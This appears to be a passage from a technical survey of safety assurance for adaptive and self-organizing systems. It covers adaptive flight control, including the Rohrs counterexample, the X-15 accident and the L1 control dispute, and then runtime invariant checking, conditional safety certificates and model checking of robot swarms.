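Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when a real plant has slightly more dynamics than its model. In their simulations, the designer assumed a first-order plant, d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*u*. The plant also contained a heavily damped second-order lag, about 15 times faster than the modelled part, which many engineers would have left out. The reference model was first-order, and the gains started at values that would have kept the system stable if held fixed.

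| Command | Disturbance added to the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8*t* | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles a second), the lags in the plant add up to half a cycle, so each correction reinforces the error it was meant to reduce. The adaptation makes this worse because it multiplies the error by another signal of the same frequency. That product generally has a constant part, which the controller keeps adding to its gain. The oscillation and the gain grow together until the loop becomes unstable.

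The second mechanism needs no special frequency. In the pitch example, suppose the command is zero, the gain has settled at *θ* = −3, and the sensor reads too high by a constant *d*. The measured pitch rate then settles at *d*/(1 + *θ*), or −*d*/2, instead of zero. The controller uses this reading both as its error and as the signal that multiplies the error, so *θ* changes at a rate of −*γ* times the reading squared. Because that square is always positive, the gain keeps drifting down, more and more slowly but without ever stopping.

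In the ideal first-order aircraft the drift would be harmless, because a more negative *θ* only makes the response stiffer. But if the control surface acts through two successive lags of 0.05 seconds each, a standard stability test shows that the loop becomes unstable once *θ* passes −36. With *γ* = 1 and a sensor error of 1, the gain takes about four hours to drift that far. With a sensor error of 0.1, it takes 400 hours, so a flight-test programme could easily finish before the instability appeared. Rohrs and colleagues also found that the time to instability in their system was inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance.

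Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the day could not "be used with confidence in practical designs". Filtering the output or the error did not help. The simulated plant broke the assumptions of the earlier proofs, so the argument does not contradict them, but every physical plant breaks those assumptions too. The work had already caused so much discussion that when it appeared in a journal in 1985, the editors printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström beside it.

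### The X-15 accident

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller in flight, on the X-15, came before most of this theory. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It raised its gains as high as it could and lowered them when it detected oscillation at about half a cycle per second in its own output. The controller had no stability proof, but it worked well, and pilots rated the aircraft as equal to or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

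On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed what happened:

- **10:31:07**, one minute after launch. The motor of an experiment in the wingtip began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the nose drifted slowly to the right.
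- **10:34:01.** Adams reported that he was in a spin, at about five times the speed of sound.
- **10:34:30.** The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive.
- **10:34:37.** The MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, an oscillation that engineers call a limit cycle.
- **10:34:54.** The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the X-15 that crashed. They simulated the aircraft with its original adaptive controller, the MH-96, and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one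 had. They then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller that had a Lyapunov stability proof, limited its gains and accounted for the control surfaces' limited travel. It supplemented a conventional controller designed at ten points along the flight path. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed the mission almost as well as an undamaged one.

Dydek and colleagues claimed that with such controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely, "without a single exception". A simulation of one assumed fault cannot support that claim. They worked from the radio transcript, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, though the real one did. The new controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from adaptation or from the proof. The proof applies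 near the planned flight path, which a spinning aircraft has left.

The NASA reconstruction used telemetry and gave a more complicated account, in which a stability proof would have addressed only part of the problem. Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance. He also seems to have read an instrument with two display modes as if it were in the other mode. Ground controllers kept telling him that he looked good, although they had clear signs of a malfunction. Barshi and colleagues thought the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it. But they also attributed the final break-up to loads from the limit cycle, which would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

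*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive controller planned for the agency's heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, still borrows concepts from the X-15's.

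### Three ways to stop the drift

After Rohrs, researchers changed the adjustment rules so that the gains could not drift without limit.

A **dead zone** switches adaptation off when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. **Leakage** adds a term that constantly pulls the gain towards zero, so the first rule becomes d*θ*/d*t* = −*γex* − *σθ*, where *σ* is a small positive number. **Projection** confines the gain to a range the designer sets in advance. If the gain reaches the edge of that range and the rule would push it further out, the controller holds it at the edge.

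The table applies each of them to the pitch example with *γ* = 1, a sensor error of 1 and a gain that starts at −3.

| Repair | What happens to *θ* | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passes −36 after about four hours, and the loop becomes unstable | |
| Dead zone for errors up to 0.5 | Stays at −3 | The designer must know how large disturbances can be, and small errors remain |
| Leakage with *σ* = 0.01 | Settles near −5.3 | The gain fades when nothing is happening |
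| Projection onto the range −10 to −1.5 | Reaches −10 after four minutes and stops | The designer must know a range that contains the ideal gain |

Leakage can leave the aircraft unstable. In calm air with a perfect sensor, the error is zero and only the leak acts on the gain, which fades from −3 to −1 in 110 seconds. At that point the controller no longer stabilises the aircraft, and the next gust starts a divergence that lasts until the error is large enough to drive the gain back down. Designers can avoid this by pulling the gain towards a good prior estimate or by making the leak proportional to the error.

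Projection keeps the Lyapunov proof intact. Suppose *θ* is at its lower limit of −10 and the rule would lower it further. Projection holds *θ* there, which adds (*θ* + 3)*ex* to d*V*/d*t*. Because *θ* + 3 is −7 and *ex* is positive, this term is negative, so *V* falls even faster than it would without projection. This works only if the ideal gain is inside the allowed range. If damage moves it outside, the proof fails and the controller cannot fully recover, like the bounded controller that could restore only 65 per cent of the response after its surface was damaged.

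Projection also helps an assessor because keeping the gain within a set range gives an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The assessor still needs a proof that covers the changing gain and the unmodelled lag together, because checking that the aircraft would be stable with the gain frozen at each value in the range isn't enough. In one of Rohrs's simulations, the system went violently unstable while its gains were well inside the region where frozen gains would have been stable. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues gave such a proof in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, using a smooth form of projection, for linear plants in which the controller can measure every variable.

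### The dispute over L1 control

A larger *γ* may shorten the period of large errors, but it reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. Raising *γ* from 1 to 100 lowers the guaranteed limit on the error from 3.6 to 0.36. At *γ* = 100, with a steady command of 1 and gains near their ideal values, the error in the pitch example swings at about 14 radians per second, close to the frequency at which Rohrs's plant lagged by half a cycle.

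*L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presents a design meant to avoid this trade-off. A predictor runs alongside the aircraft and rapidly updates an estimate of everything the designer does not know. A filter removes fast changes from that estimate, and the controller cancels what remains. The developers' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* describes the main contribution as separating adaptation from robustness, so that adaptation can be as fast as the computer allows while the loop keeps a guaranteed tolerance of delay. The developers also claim error limits that engineers can calculate beforehand and that hold from the first moment. The basic proof provides neither the delay tolerance nor the error limits.

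Critics replied that the resulting controller is hardly adaptive. Ortega and Panteley, in *L1–"Adaptive" Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, argued that it is equivalent to a fixed proportional-integral (PI) controller plus a disturbance that dies away. A PI controller responds to the current error and to the error accumulated over time.

The pitch example shows how this can happen. Let the command be zero, and write the aircraft as d*x*/d*t* = −2*x* + *u* + *w*, where *w* is the unknown part. The predictor follows the same equation, with a predicted pitch rate *x̂* and an estimate *ŵ*:

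d*x̂*/d*t* = −2*x̂* + *u* + *ŵ*.

The filtered control follows d*u*/d*t* = −*c*(*u* + *ŵ*), where *c* is the filter's speed. But by the predictor's own equation, *u* + *ŵ* is equal to d*x̂*/d*t* + 2*x̂*. Substituting this and adding up over time gives

*u* = −*cx̂* − 2*c* × (accumulated total of *x̂*) + a constant.

The estimate and the adaptation speed have both dropped out, leaving a PI controller that acts on the predicted pitch rate, which approaches the real one. Acting on the real pitch rate, that controller would stabilise this aircraft only when *c* is greater than 1. Ortega and Panteley argue that when the PI controller fails to stabilise a plant, the L1 controller fails too.

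In *L1-Adaptive control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) analysed a simple plant and concluded that the filter added in L1 control makes performance and stability margins worse than in standard adaptive control. Hovakimyan's group published detailed rebuttals of both papers. Supporters can also cite a flight test on a small unmanned aircraft, in which a team artificially injected unmodelled dynamics to reproduce the conditions of the Rohrs counterexample, and an L1 loop stayed stable.

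That flight counters Rohrs's objection but not Ortega and Panteley's, because a well-chosen PI controller might have done the same. Their algebra is hard to dispute for the version of L1 that it covers. If they are right, though, certification would be easier, because an assessor who can replace an adaptive controller with an equivalent fixed one can use the ordinary process, with a fixed configuration and repeatable tests.

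### NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project put neural networks into a modified F-15 fighter to test whether they could help a damaged aircraft. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* describes the first design, in which the network estimated the aircraft's stability and control derivatives. These are the numbers that describe how strongly the aircraft reacts to its own motion and to each control surface, like *a* and *b* in the pitch example. A second program used these estimates to calculate the gains, so the network did not move the control surfaces directly.

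The network was a Dynamic Cell Structure, which is self-organizing because it builds its own layout through local rules. Each cell represents a typical flight condition. When new data arrive, the network finds the two closest cells and strengthens the link between them, while unused links fade. It also moves the closest cell and its neighbours towards the new data. Periodically, it adds a cell where its errors have been largest. The number of cells and the pattern of links therefore depend on the conditions the aircraft has flown through.

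Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* reports tests in which this network learned during flight. The engineers did not feed its output into the control loop, so they could test the learning without risking the aircraft. NASA considered the tests a success for both the network and the program that estimated the derivatives.

Sampath Yerramalla and colleagues at West Virginia University analysed the same network with Lyapunov's method. They measured error roughly as the distance between the flight data and the nearest cells. If a cell at 0.8 represents data at 1.0 and moves half of the remaining distance at each step, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. They showed that the network settles when the data have a fixed pattern. Damage to the aircraft changes the pattern and can make the error jump, so they also proposed monitors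 for the network's stability in flight. Even if the network settles, the aircraft may not be stable. The network can converge on wrong derivatives because a sensor is wrong, and a proof about the network alone leaves out the feedback loop that runs from the network through the gains and the aircraft back to the data.

The later version of the system dropped the estimation step and did not try to identify what had failed. A direct adaptive controller compared the aircraft with a reference model, and a neural network corrected the commands according to the error. The network's learning rule included a form of leakage that grows with the error. Pilots flew the system with two simulated failures.

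In one, the software froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching moment, as in the toy controller when damage halved *b*, and it also made the aircraft roll. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without adaptation. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but it also introduced a tendency for the pilot and aircraft to set each other oscillating in roll. A Lyapunov proof like the one above would not rule this out, because it treats the pilot's command as an outside signal. A pilot who reacts to the aircraft closes a second loop, and the aircraft may follow its model closely while both of them oscillate.

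The other failure suddenly made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Adaptation improved the aircraft's stability margins and brought its behaviour closer to the reference model. But the network kept changing as long as the pilot was manoeuvring, and NASA's engineers judged that its convergence needed more work. These results come from a few flights with staged failures.

### From a theorem to a certificate

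In 2008, Jacklin noted that adaptive flight control still had no agreed certification plan, too few tools for analysing whether and how fast a learning controller converges, and no accepted measures of how well it performs in abnormal flight. A Lyapunov proof meets only part of the demand for complete specification that Bhattacharyya and colleagues identified in 2015. It establishes where the error ends up but not how it gets there, and the aircraft can break before the error settles. Nguyen's 2018 NASA presentation, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, still had certification gaps as one of its main headings.

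Stability proofs are less developed for controllers that learn by trial and error. Annaswamy and Fradkov wrote in 2021 that proving stability for control based on reinforcement learning was difficult and that few had attempted it, even under extra assumptions. Such a controller typically learns to do well on average over many random disturbances, and designers estimate that average by sampling. The average can be good even if a few disturbances make the system unstable, whereas a Lyapunov proof must hold for every disturbance it covers.

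The missing measures can be hard to supply even for the simplest adaptive controller. Engineers describe a fixed controller by its margins, such as how many times stronger its reaction could become before the loop went unstable. In the pitch example with two lags, the loop reaches its stability limit at *θ* = −36, so a controller frozen at −3 has a margin of 12 and one frozen at −10 has a margin of 3.6. If projection allows any gain between −10 and −1.5, the applicant could report the worst margin, 3.6, but that figure assumes a frozen gain, and an adaptive controller's gain changes during operation. The applicant needs a margin for the whole system as it adapts, and a requirement to compare it with.

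## Setting limits within which a system may reorganize itself

A designer can rule out dangerous values of an adaptive gain by confining it to a range, without fixing its exact value. Machines that reassign their own jobs have no single number to confine, so their designer can instead write a condition that every arrangement of jobs must satisfy and let the machines use any arrangement that does. Ten robots and ten jobs allow more than three million one-to-one assignments, far too many to approve individually, but the condition may take only a few lines.

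### The observer and the controller

Organic computing is a research field that borrows ideas from living things to build self-organizing computer systems. Its usual design has two layers. In a factory, for example, the lower layer is the robots doing the work. In the upper layer, an observer monitors the robots and a controller changes their configuration. Nafz and colleagues refined this observer/controller architecture so that the upper layer intervenes only when the robots' configuration is unacceptable. The upper layer can be one central program, a separate program on each robot, or a hierarchy of programs.

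Separating the layers lets engineers verify the robots' programs on the assumption that the controller supplies only acceptable configurations, then show separately that it does.

Nafz and colleagues call the set of acceptable states the "corridor of correct behaviour" and the condition that defines this set the "invariant". The term "invariant" is slightly misleading, because an invariant normally holds in every state a system can reach, and no controller can stop a drill from snapping. The cell can maintain only a weaker rule, that either the condition holds or the affected robots are standing still. Even this rule fails briefly after a drill snaps, until the observer detects the break, which is one reason to set a limit such as "all robots shall stop within 0.3 seconds".

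### Restoring the invariant, step by step

Nafz and colleagues' method, the Restore Invariant Approach, works like this:

1. At design time, engineers write the invariant as a condition on the system's present state, so that a program can check it at any moment. "Every part will eventually leave the cell" would not do, because checking it would require predicting the future.
2. In operation, the observer watches for violations. A failure can cause one, but so can a new machine, if the engineers wrote the invariant so that an idle machine violates it.
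3. The controller signals the affected machines to enter a passive state in which they do nothing that could disrupt the change. Often the rest of the system can keep working, although deciding which machines to stop is a hard problem in itself.
4. A search program proposes a new configuration.
5. A result checker, which is a small verified program, tests the proposal against the invariant. If the proposal fails, the checker blocks it and can report which conditions it broke and for which machines, so that the search program can try again.
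6. The controller installs the accepted configuration and releases the machines.

A system can keep running in the passive state. In the virtual power plants that Nafz and colleagues studied, generators stay on their old schedule until a new one is ready, while a separate mechanism makes small corrections to their output to match demand. The power plants therefore depend on that mechanism for safety during reorganization, whereas the factory cell can stop. The invariant for the power plants includes physical limits, such as how fast each generator can change its output. If a biogas plant is producing 2 megawatts and can change its output by at most 0.5 megawatts per time step, the checker must reject a schedule that sets its output at 3 megawatts in the next step.

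### A drill breaks

Each of the factory cell's three robots has a drill, a screw inserter and a screwdriver, and uses one at a time. Nafz and colleagues' invariant for the simplest version of the cell covers only the tools, and an extended version adds the carts' routes. A simplified invariant covering both tools and routes has three conditions.

The jobs are D (drill), I (insert) and T (tighten), and a different robot does each one. Robot *a*(*j*) does job *j*, and *W*(*r*) is the set of jobs for which robot *r* has a working tool. Each part stops at robots *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, in that order. The set *C* contains every pair (*r*, *q*) for which a cart can carry a part from robot *r* to robot *q*.

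- Every job goes to a robot with a working tool for it: *j* ∈ *W*(*a*(*j*)) for *j* = D, I and T.
- Parts visit the robots in the order of the jobs: *s*₁ = *a*(D), *s*₂ = *a*(I) and *s*₃ = *a*(T).
- A cart can make each trip: (*s*₁, *s*₂) ∈ *C* and (*s*₂, *s*₃) ∈ *C*.

Suppose one cart runs between robots 1 and 2 and the other between robots 2 and 3, in both directions. Robot 1 drills, robot 2 inserts and robot 3 tightens. Then robot 1's drill snaps. D is no longer in *W*(1), so the first condition fails and the robots stop.

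The smallest repair would be to swap the jobs of robots 1 and 2 and leave robot 3 alone. Another would be to run the line backwards.

| | Swap robots 1 and 2 | Run the line backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drill, insert, tighten | Robots 2, 1, 3 | Robots 3, 2, 1 |
| Working tools | Yes | Yes |
| Stops in the right order | Yes: 2, 1, 3 | Yes: 3, 2, 1 |
| Carts for both trips | No: none runs from 1 to 3 | Yes |
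| Result | Rejected | Accepted |

Only one of the six possible assignments satisfies the invariant, and it runs the line backwards. Robot 2 has to insert because it is the only robot that both carts reach. Robot 1 can no longer drill, so robot 3 has to drill and robot 1 takes the remaining task.

Because the invariant constrains the configuration rather than the parts the factory produces, Nafz and colleagues also require that the steps completed on each part always form the beginning of the sequence drill, insert, tighten. A part that has only been drilled meets this requirement, while one with a screw but no hole does not. All three steps must be complete before a part leaves the cell. Habermaier (2016), in *Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models*, modelled a larger family of these cells and avoided the problem of half-finished parts by discarding them whenever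 the cell reorganized.

Nafz and colleagues use rely/guarantee reasoning to prove that the robots keep the steps in order. Each robot guarantees its own behaviour as long as everything around it behaves as assumed. It guarantees that it will not change its own job, will do nothing while the controller has stopped it, and will not restart until the controller releases it. It relies on the controller to change its job only while the robot is stopped. The proof makes no assumption about the tools, so it allows any of them to break at any time.

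Nafz and colleagues then use a general theorem by Bäumler and colleagues to combine the individual guarantees into one for the whole cell. The theorem has a proof in KIV, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. If all the robots are identical, engineers need to verify only one of them, and the result holds for any finite number of robots, even if some join or leave during operation. This is consistent with the theorem that no algorithm can verify every design at every size, because here people construct a proof for one kind of design, with deliberately restricted interactions.

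### Why checking the result is enough

Proposing an assignment can be much harder than checking one. With ten robots and ten jobs, a search program may have to search millions of assignments, but the checker needs only a few dozen look-ups to test each proposal. The search program might be a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters its better proposals, or a neural network. Such a program could be infeasible to verify directly and may well produce some invalid proposals.

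With the checker in place, engineers don't need to verify the search program to ensure safety. Proposals can reach the robots only through the checker, and engineers have proved that it passes only proposals that satisfy the invariant. Every new configuration that reaches the robots therefore satisfies the invariant, however the search program found it. In the late 1980s, computer scientists had proposed checking a program's results instead of the program itself, and Nafz and colleagues added formal verification of the checker.

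A developer could therefore replace a constraint solver with a neural network, or let the network keep learning from each reorganization, without redoing this part of the proof. EASA applies similar reasoning in its proposal to exempt ground tools from qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. The method suits discrete choices such as job assignments, which the checker can examine once before they take effect, but a moving robot arm needs a guard that acts throughout the motion.

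The argument depends on the checker having accurate information. If the cell's records list a snapped drill as working, the checker will approve an assignment that uses it. The checker's code must also match the design that the engineers verified. Habermaier pointed out that the code could contain bugs that a proof about the design would not reveal, so the code still needs testing.

The search program needs testing too. In Habermaier's work, tests found several bugs in the original version of a controller that used a constraint solver, which sometimes generated invalid configurations and sometimes missed valid ones. A correct checker would block the invalid configurations, but it can't recover a valid one that the search program doesn't find.

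One way to close the gap between a verified design and its code is to run the same definitions that the proofs are about. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) does this for a monitor that oversees robots working alongside people. The developers wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a language for both programming and computer-checked proof, and proved, among other things, that it prevents the robot from continuing when that would be unsafe. They demonstrated it on a collaborative assembly example but have not yet tried it on physical robots, where sensing errors could still undermine a correct monitor.

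### What the invariant does not guarantee

An invariant protects only against hazards its designers thought to include. The cell's three conditions cover tools, order and transport, but not whether robot 1, reassigned from drilling to tightening screws, swings its arm into a walkway that was safe before. The checker would approve that assignment because it meets all three conditions. Habermaier's fault analysis of the cell also showed that a robot with a valid assignment could damage parts by picking up the wrong tool without detecting the mistake.

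A valid configuration may not exist. Suppose robot 3's drill snaps after the cell has reversed its line. Robot 2 still has a working drill, so the cell has a tool for every job. But if robot 2 drills, robots 1 and 3 have to do the other two jobs, and no cart runs between them, so all three robots stay stopped. Counting spare tools would have overestimated how many failures the cell could survive.

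Nafz and colleagues' specification allows this outcome because it requires that the robots restart only in a valid configuration, but not that the controller ever finds one. Their proof therefore covers a safety property (something bad never happens) but not a liveness property (something good eventually happens). In a system that cannot stop, failing to find a configuration may itself be dangerous.

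The search can also fail when a valid configuration exists. Genetic algorithms are partly random and may miss it, and any search may run out of time. The requirement suggested earlier for the factory cell allows 30 seconds, after which the robots stay stopped. Checking the new configuration also takes time. Habermaier proposed analysing which further faults each new configuration could survive before putting it into use, but full analyses of six example cells took from ten seconds to almost five hours. He had not yet applied the approach to a real system.

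A system may also reorganize endlessly. Suppose a loose connection makes a drill appear to fail every 20 seconds and then recover, while each reorganization takes 30 seconds. The cell might never resume work, even though every step follows the rules. Nafz and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee progress if failures may occur arbitrarily often, so a proof of progress has to assume a limit on how often they occur.

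A designer can impose part of that limit. For example, the controller could lock out any tool after its third reported fault until a technician inspects it. The cell has nine tools, so tool faults could then trigger at most 27 reorganizations between inspections. However, some working tools would stay locked out because of faulty sensors.

Temporary violations make it harder to say when such a system has failed. If a cell breaks its invariant when a drill snaps and then recovers, it has worked as intended. In *Model-Based Testing for Self-Organization Mechanisms*, Eberhardinger (2018) therefore defined failure to allow for recovery. He evaluated a test method on five case studies, including the production cell. The method used features specific to self-organization to detect failures up to 500 times faster. Faster detection helps developers find more faults before release, but it does not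 show how many remain.

### Conditional certificates for machines from different makers

The designers of the factory cell know what kinds of machine may join it, but a farmer may connect a tractor from one manufacturer to a baler from another. Some balers can control the tractor's speed and steering, so the safety of each machine depends on the other. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) reported that the products then on sale worked only for specific pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together. With 20 tractors and 30 implements, that approach could require 600 analyses.

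Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, would need only one certificate for each of the 50 machines. Schneider and Trapp described in 2013 how to specify these certificates and evaluate them during operation. Each certificate lists guarantees, the safety properties a machine can offer to others. A guarantee may depend on demands, which are properties the machine needs from others, and on runtime evidence, which covers any other conditions that need checking during operation. Simple "and" and "or" rules link each guarantee to the demands and evidence it depends on.

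Safety experts, independent organizations or authorities would issue a ConSert after checking the safety argument by hand, as they would for a conventional certificate. The machines would then only have to check whether the ConSert's conditions hold.

In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a tractor must stand still while the baler ejects a bale, because it could kill a bystander if it moved off by itself. This protection must meet performance level d on the agricultural industry's scale when the machines work near houses, and the less strict level c elsewhere, where bystanders are rarer. If the baler requires this protection from the tractor and the tractor can guarantee only level c, the baler could still offer full automation in remote fields, using satellite positioning and a map to determine its location. Near houses it would fall back to a limited mode, with no automatic steering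 and no starting from a standstill. The positioning would itself have to be reliable enough for this purpose, which Schneider and colleagues assumed for the example.

### A pairing of two trucks

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) works through the pairing of two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A person drives the leading truck, and a computer controls the speed of the one behind. The follower needs the leader's speed, which the leader can measure more accurately than the follower can and send by radio.

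The leader has two ways to determine its speed, from its wheels and from its engine. Its guarantee depends on which of them are working:

| Leader's speed measurements | Leader's guarantee | What the follower can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and engine measurements both working | Error of at most 2 km/h | Drive at the shortest distance |
| Only the engine measurement working | Error of at most 4 km/h | Drive at a longer distance |
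| Engine measurement failed | None | Not drive in a platoon |

The follower also needs runtime evidence that messages arrive within 300 milliseconds and that its own speed measurement works. If the leader's wheel sensor fails on the road, the follower switches to the weaker demand and increases the distance, so the trucks don't have to separate completely.

The larger speed error requires a longer gap between the vehicles. A safe distance is the follower's stopping distance, including the distance it travels while reacting, minus the leader's braking distance. If the leader brakes at 9.81 m/s², it stops from 80 km/h in 25.2 m and from 78 km/h in 23.9 m. A follower that could be overestimating the leader's speed by 2 km/h therefore has to add about 1.2 m to the gap, or about 2.5 m if the error could be 4 km/h.

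### Checks at connection and in operation

*Overture*, part of a 2022 online book by Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that developed ConSerts, describes two kinds of check. When machines connect, software checks whether their certificates are compatible in principle. A guarantee and a demand must refer to the same type of service and the same quantity, and their ranges must match. During operation, monitors on each machine repeatedly check which guarantees hold.

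Whether the guaranteed range must lie inside the demanded range or contain it depends on the quantity. The follower demands a speed error between 0 and 2 km/h, so the guaranteed range must lie inside the demanded one, and a guarantee of 0 to 4 km/h fails. If a robot needs up to 0.4 seconds to stop before a person can reach it, the guaranteed range must contain the demanded one, so a sensor that guarantees up to 0.5 seconds of warning is good enough. If an engineer applied the robot's rule to the trucks, the software would accept a speed error of 4 km/h when the follower can tolerate only 2.

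The monitors also have to deal with unreliable readings, so in Fraunhofer IESE's design they use the majority of several recent samples. With three samples, a single false reading cannot cancel a guarantee, but a real fault takes two samples to register. At ten samples a second, waiting for the second sample adds a tenth of a second, so the safe distance has to include the 2.2 m that a truck at 80 km/h travels in that time.

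Fraunhofer IESE's main worked example is a robot that picks items from boxes on a bench it shares with a person. A laser scanner watches the surrounding floor and guarantees a minimum time before a person could reach the robot, assuming that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. Part of the scanned zone only compensates for the scanner's delay and measurement errors. If the zone extends 0.8 metres beyond that part, the scanner can guarantee 0.5 seconds. Allowing 0.05 seconds for network delay leaves 0.45 seconds, so the robot may run in a mode that needs 0.4 seconds to stop but not in one that needs 0.7. A health and safety engineer must also approve the installation, and the monitor treats that approval as runtime evidence.

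In 2021, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos showed how to generate the monitors' code automatically and tested the idea on robot-assisted manufacturing. The code is short enough for a person to review. Fraunhofer IESE counts about 150 lines of fixed code plus ten lines for each element of the certificate. In 2022, however, the institute could not yet validate the compiler that turns this code into a working program.

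Industrial use is harder to judge because Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts*, a web page for companies, lists methods, tools and runtime libraries but names no product that uses them. The truck pairing came from an industrial case study and the picking robot from a research demonstrator. Both show that engineers can build the certificates, but not how well the certificates work over years of use with machines from many manufacturers.

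Wider use would also require manufacturers to agree on terminology. Two certificates can match only if both manufacturers mean the same thing by "speed error", and Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organizations to define such terms for each industry.

Even with shared terms, checking each connection can miss a fault in the group. Schneider and colleagues warn that a combination of safe components is not automatically safe. The 21 units that failed to converge on a common speed would pass any pairwise test, because any two of them converge smoothly. A ConSert could prevent the problem by requiring runtime evidence that fewer than 20 units are connected, but engineers would first have to derive that limit from a model of the whole group.

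## Checking group behaviour with mathematical models

One line of algebra was enough to find the safe size of the group that had to agree on a speed, because every unit always followed the same simple rule. Few groups are this regular. When units switch between tasks, wait for one another or break down, engineers can use model checking, in which they describe the group as a set of states and have a computer search them.

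### How a model checker works

An engineer gives the checker a model and a property. The model lists the states each unit can be in and the steps between them. The property is a condition the system must meet, for example that two trains are never in the tunnel together. Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. If the property fails, the checker reports a sequence of steps that breaks it.

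The two booking programs that could deadlock are a small example. Each program holds no locks, holds one, holds both or has finished, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 joint states. Three of these are impossible because both programs would hold the same lock. The checker visits the other 13 and finds the deadlock, a state two steps from the start in which neither program has finished and neither can continue. It cannot miss this state because it tries every order of events.

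Habermaier recounts a case from NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Before launch, a model checker found five concurrency errors in a model of the flight software that extensive testing had missed. After launch, an error of the same form caused a deadlock in a part of the software that nobody had model checked.

### Too many states

Twenty units with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states. A checker that examined a million of them a second would need about three million years to examine them all. If the units are interchangeable, the checker can record only how many units are in each state. That leaves 10,015,005 possibilities, which it could examine in about ten seconds.

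Counting is valid only if it doesn't matter which unit is in which state. In the factory cell it does matter, because the carts connect some robots and not others, so a broken drill on robot 1 has different consequences from one on robot 2. Counting would also leave out much of what happened in the beacon swarm, because a count of one robot with dead motors and nine working robots does not show whether the broken robot is at the edge of the group or in the middle.

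Checkers can also compress a large set of states into a single formula. In *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros (2015) timed such a checker on a model of a railway tunnel. Priority and normal trains share the tunnel, and a controller admits one at a time.

| Trains of each kind | Time to check |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 seconds |
| 20 | 128 seconds |
| 30 | 1,317 seconds |
| 40 | No result within an hour |

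With 30 trains of each kind, the model has about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ reachable states, so compression helps a great deal. But the time still grew about tenfold from 20 trains of each kind to 30.

### A swarm that collects food

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, by Konur, Dixon and Fisher, uses counting to analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots that search for food and bring it back to a nest. Each robot is searching, grabbing food, carrying it home, returning without any, or resting. At each step, a searching robot has a set chance of finding food, and it gives up after 50 seconds. A robot trying to grab food succeeds with probability 0.8 and loses sight of it with probability 0.1. Each delivery gives the swarm 250 units of energy. A robot uses 50 units per step when searching or grabbing, and much less when resting.

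A hundred robots with five possible activities each have about 10⁷⁰ joint states, excluding timers. Konur and colleagues instead counted how many robots were doing each activity, wrote equations for how those counts change, and entered the equations into PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They reported that they could not have checked even tens of robots without this method, but did not report how long the checks took.

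| Property | Settings covered | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| From 2,000 seconds on, the swarm's energy never falls below its starting level of 2,000,000 | 100 to 500 robots, chance of finding food from 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| As food becomes scarcer, energy stays above 1,900,000 | 100 to 500 robots | 1 |
| As food becomes scarcer, energy passes 3,000,000 and is above it at the end | 100 to 500 robots | 0.31 |
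| From 2,000 seconds on, at least ten robots are searching | 100 to 200 robots, which leave the nest more readily when others bring back food | 0.99 |

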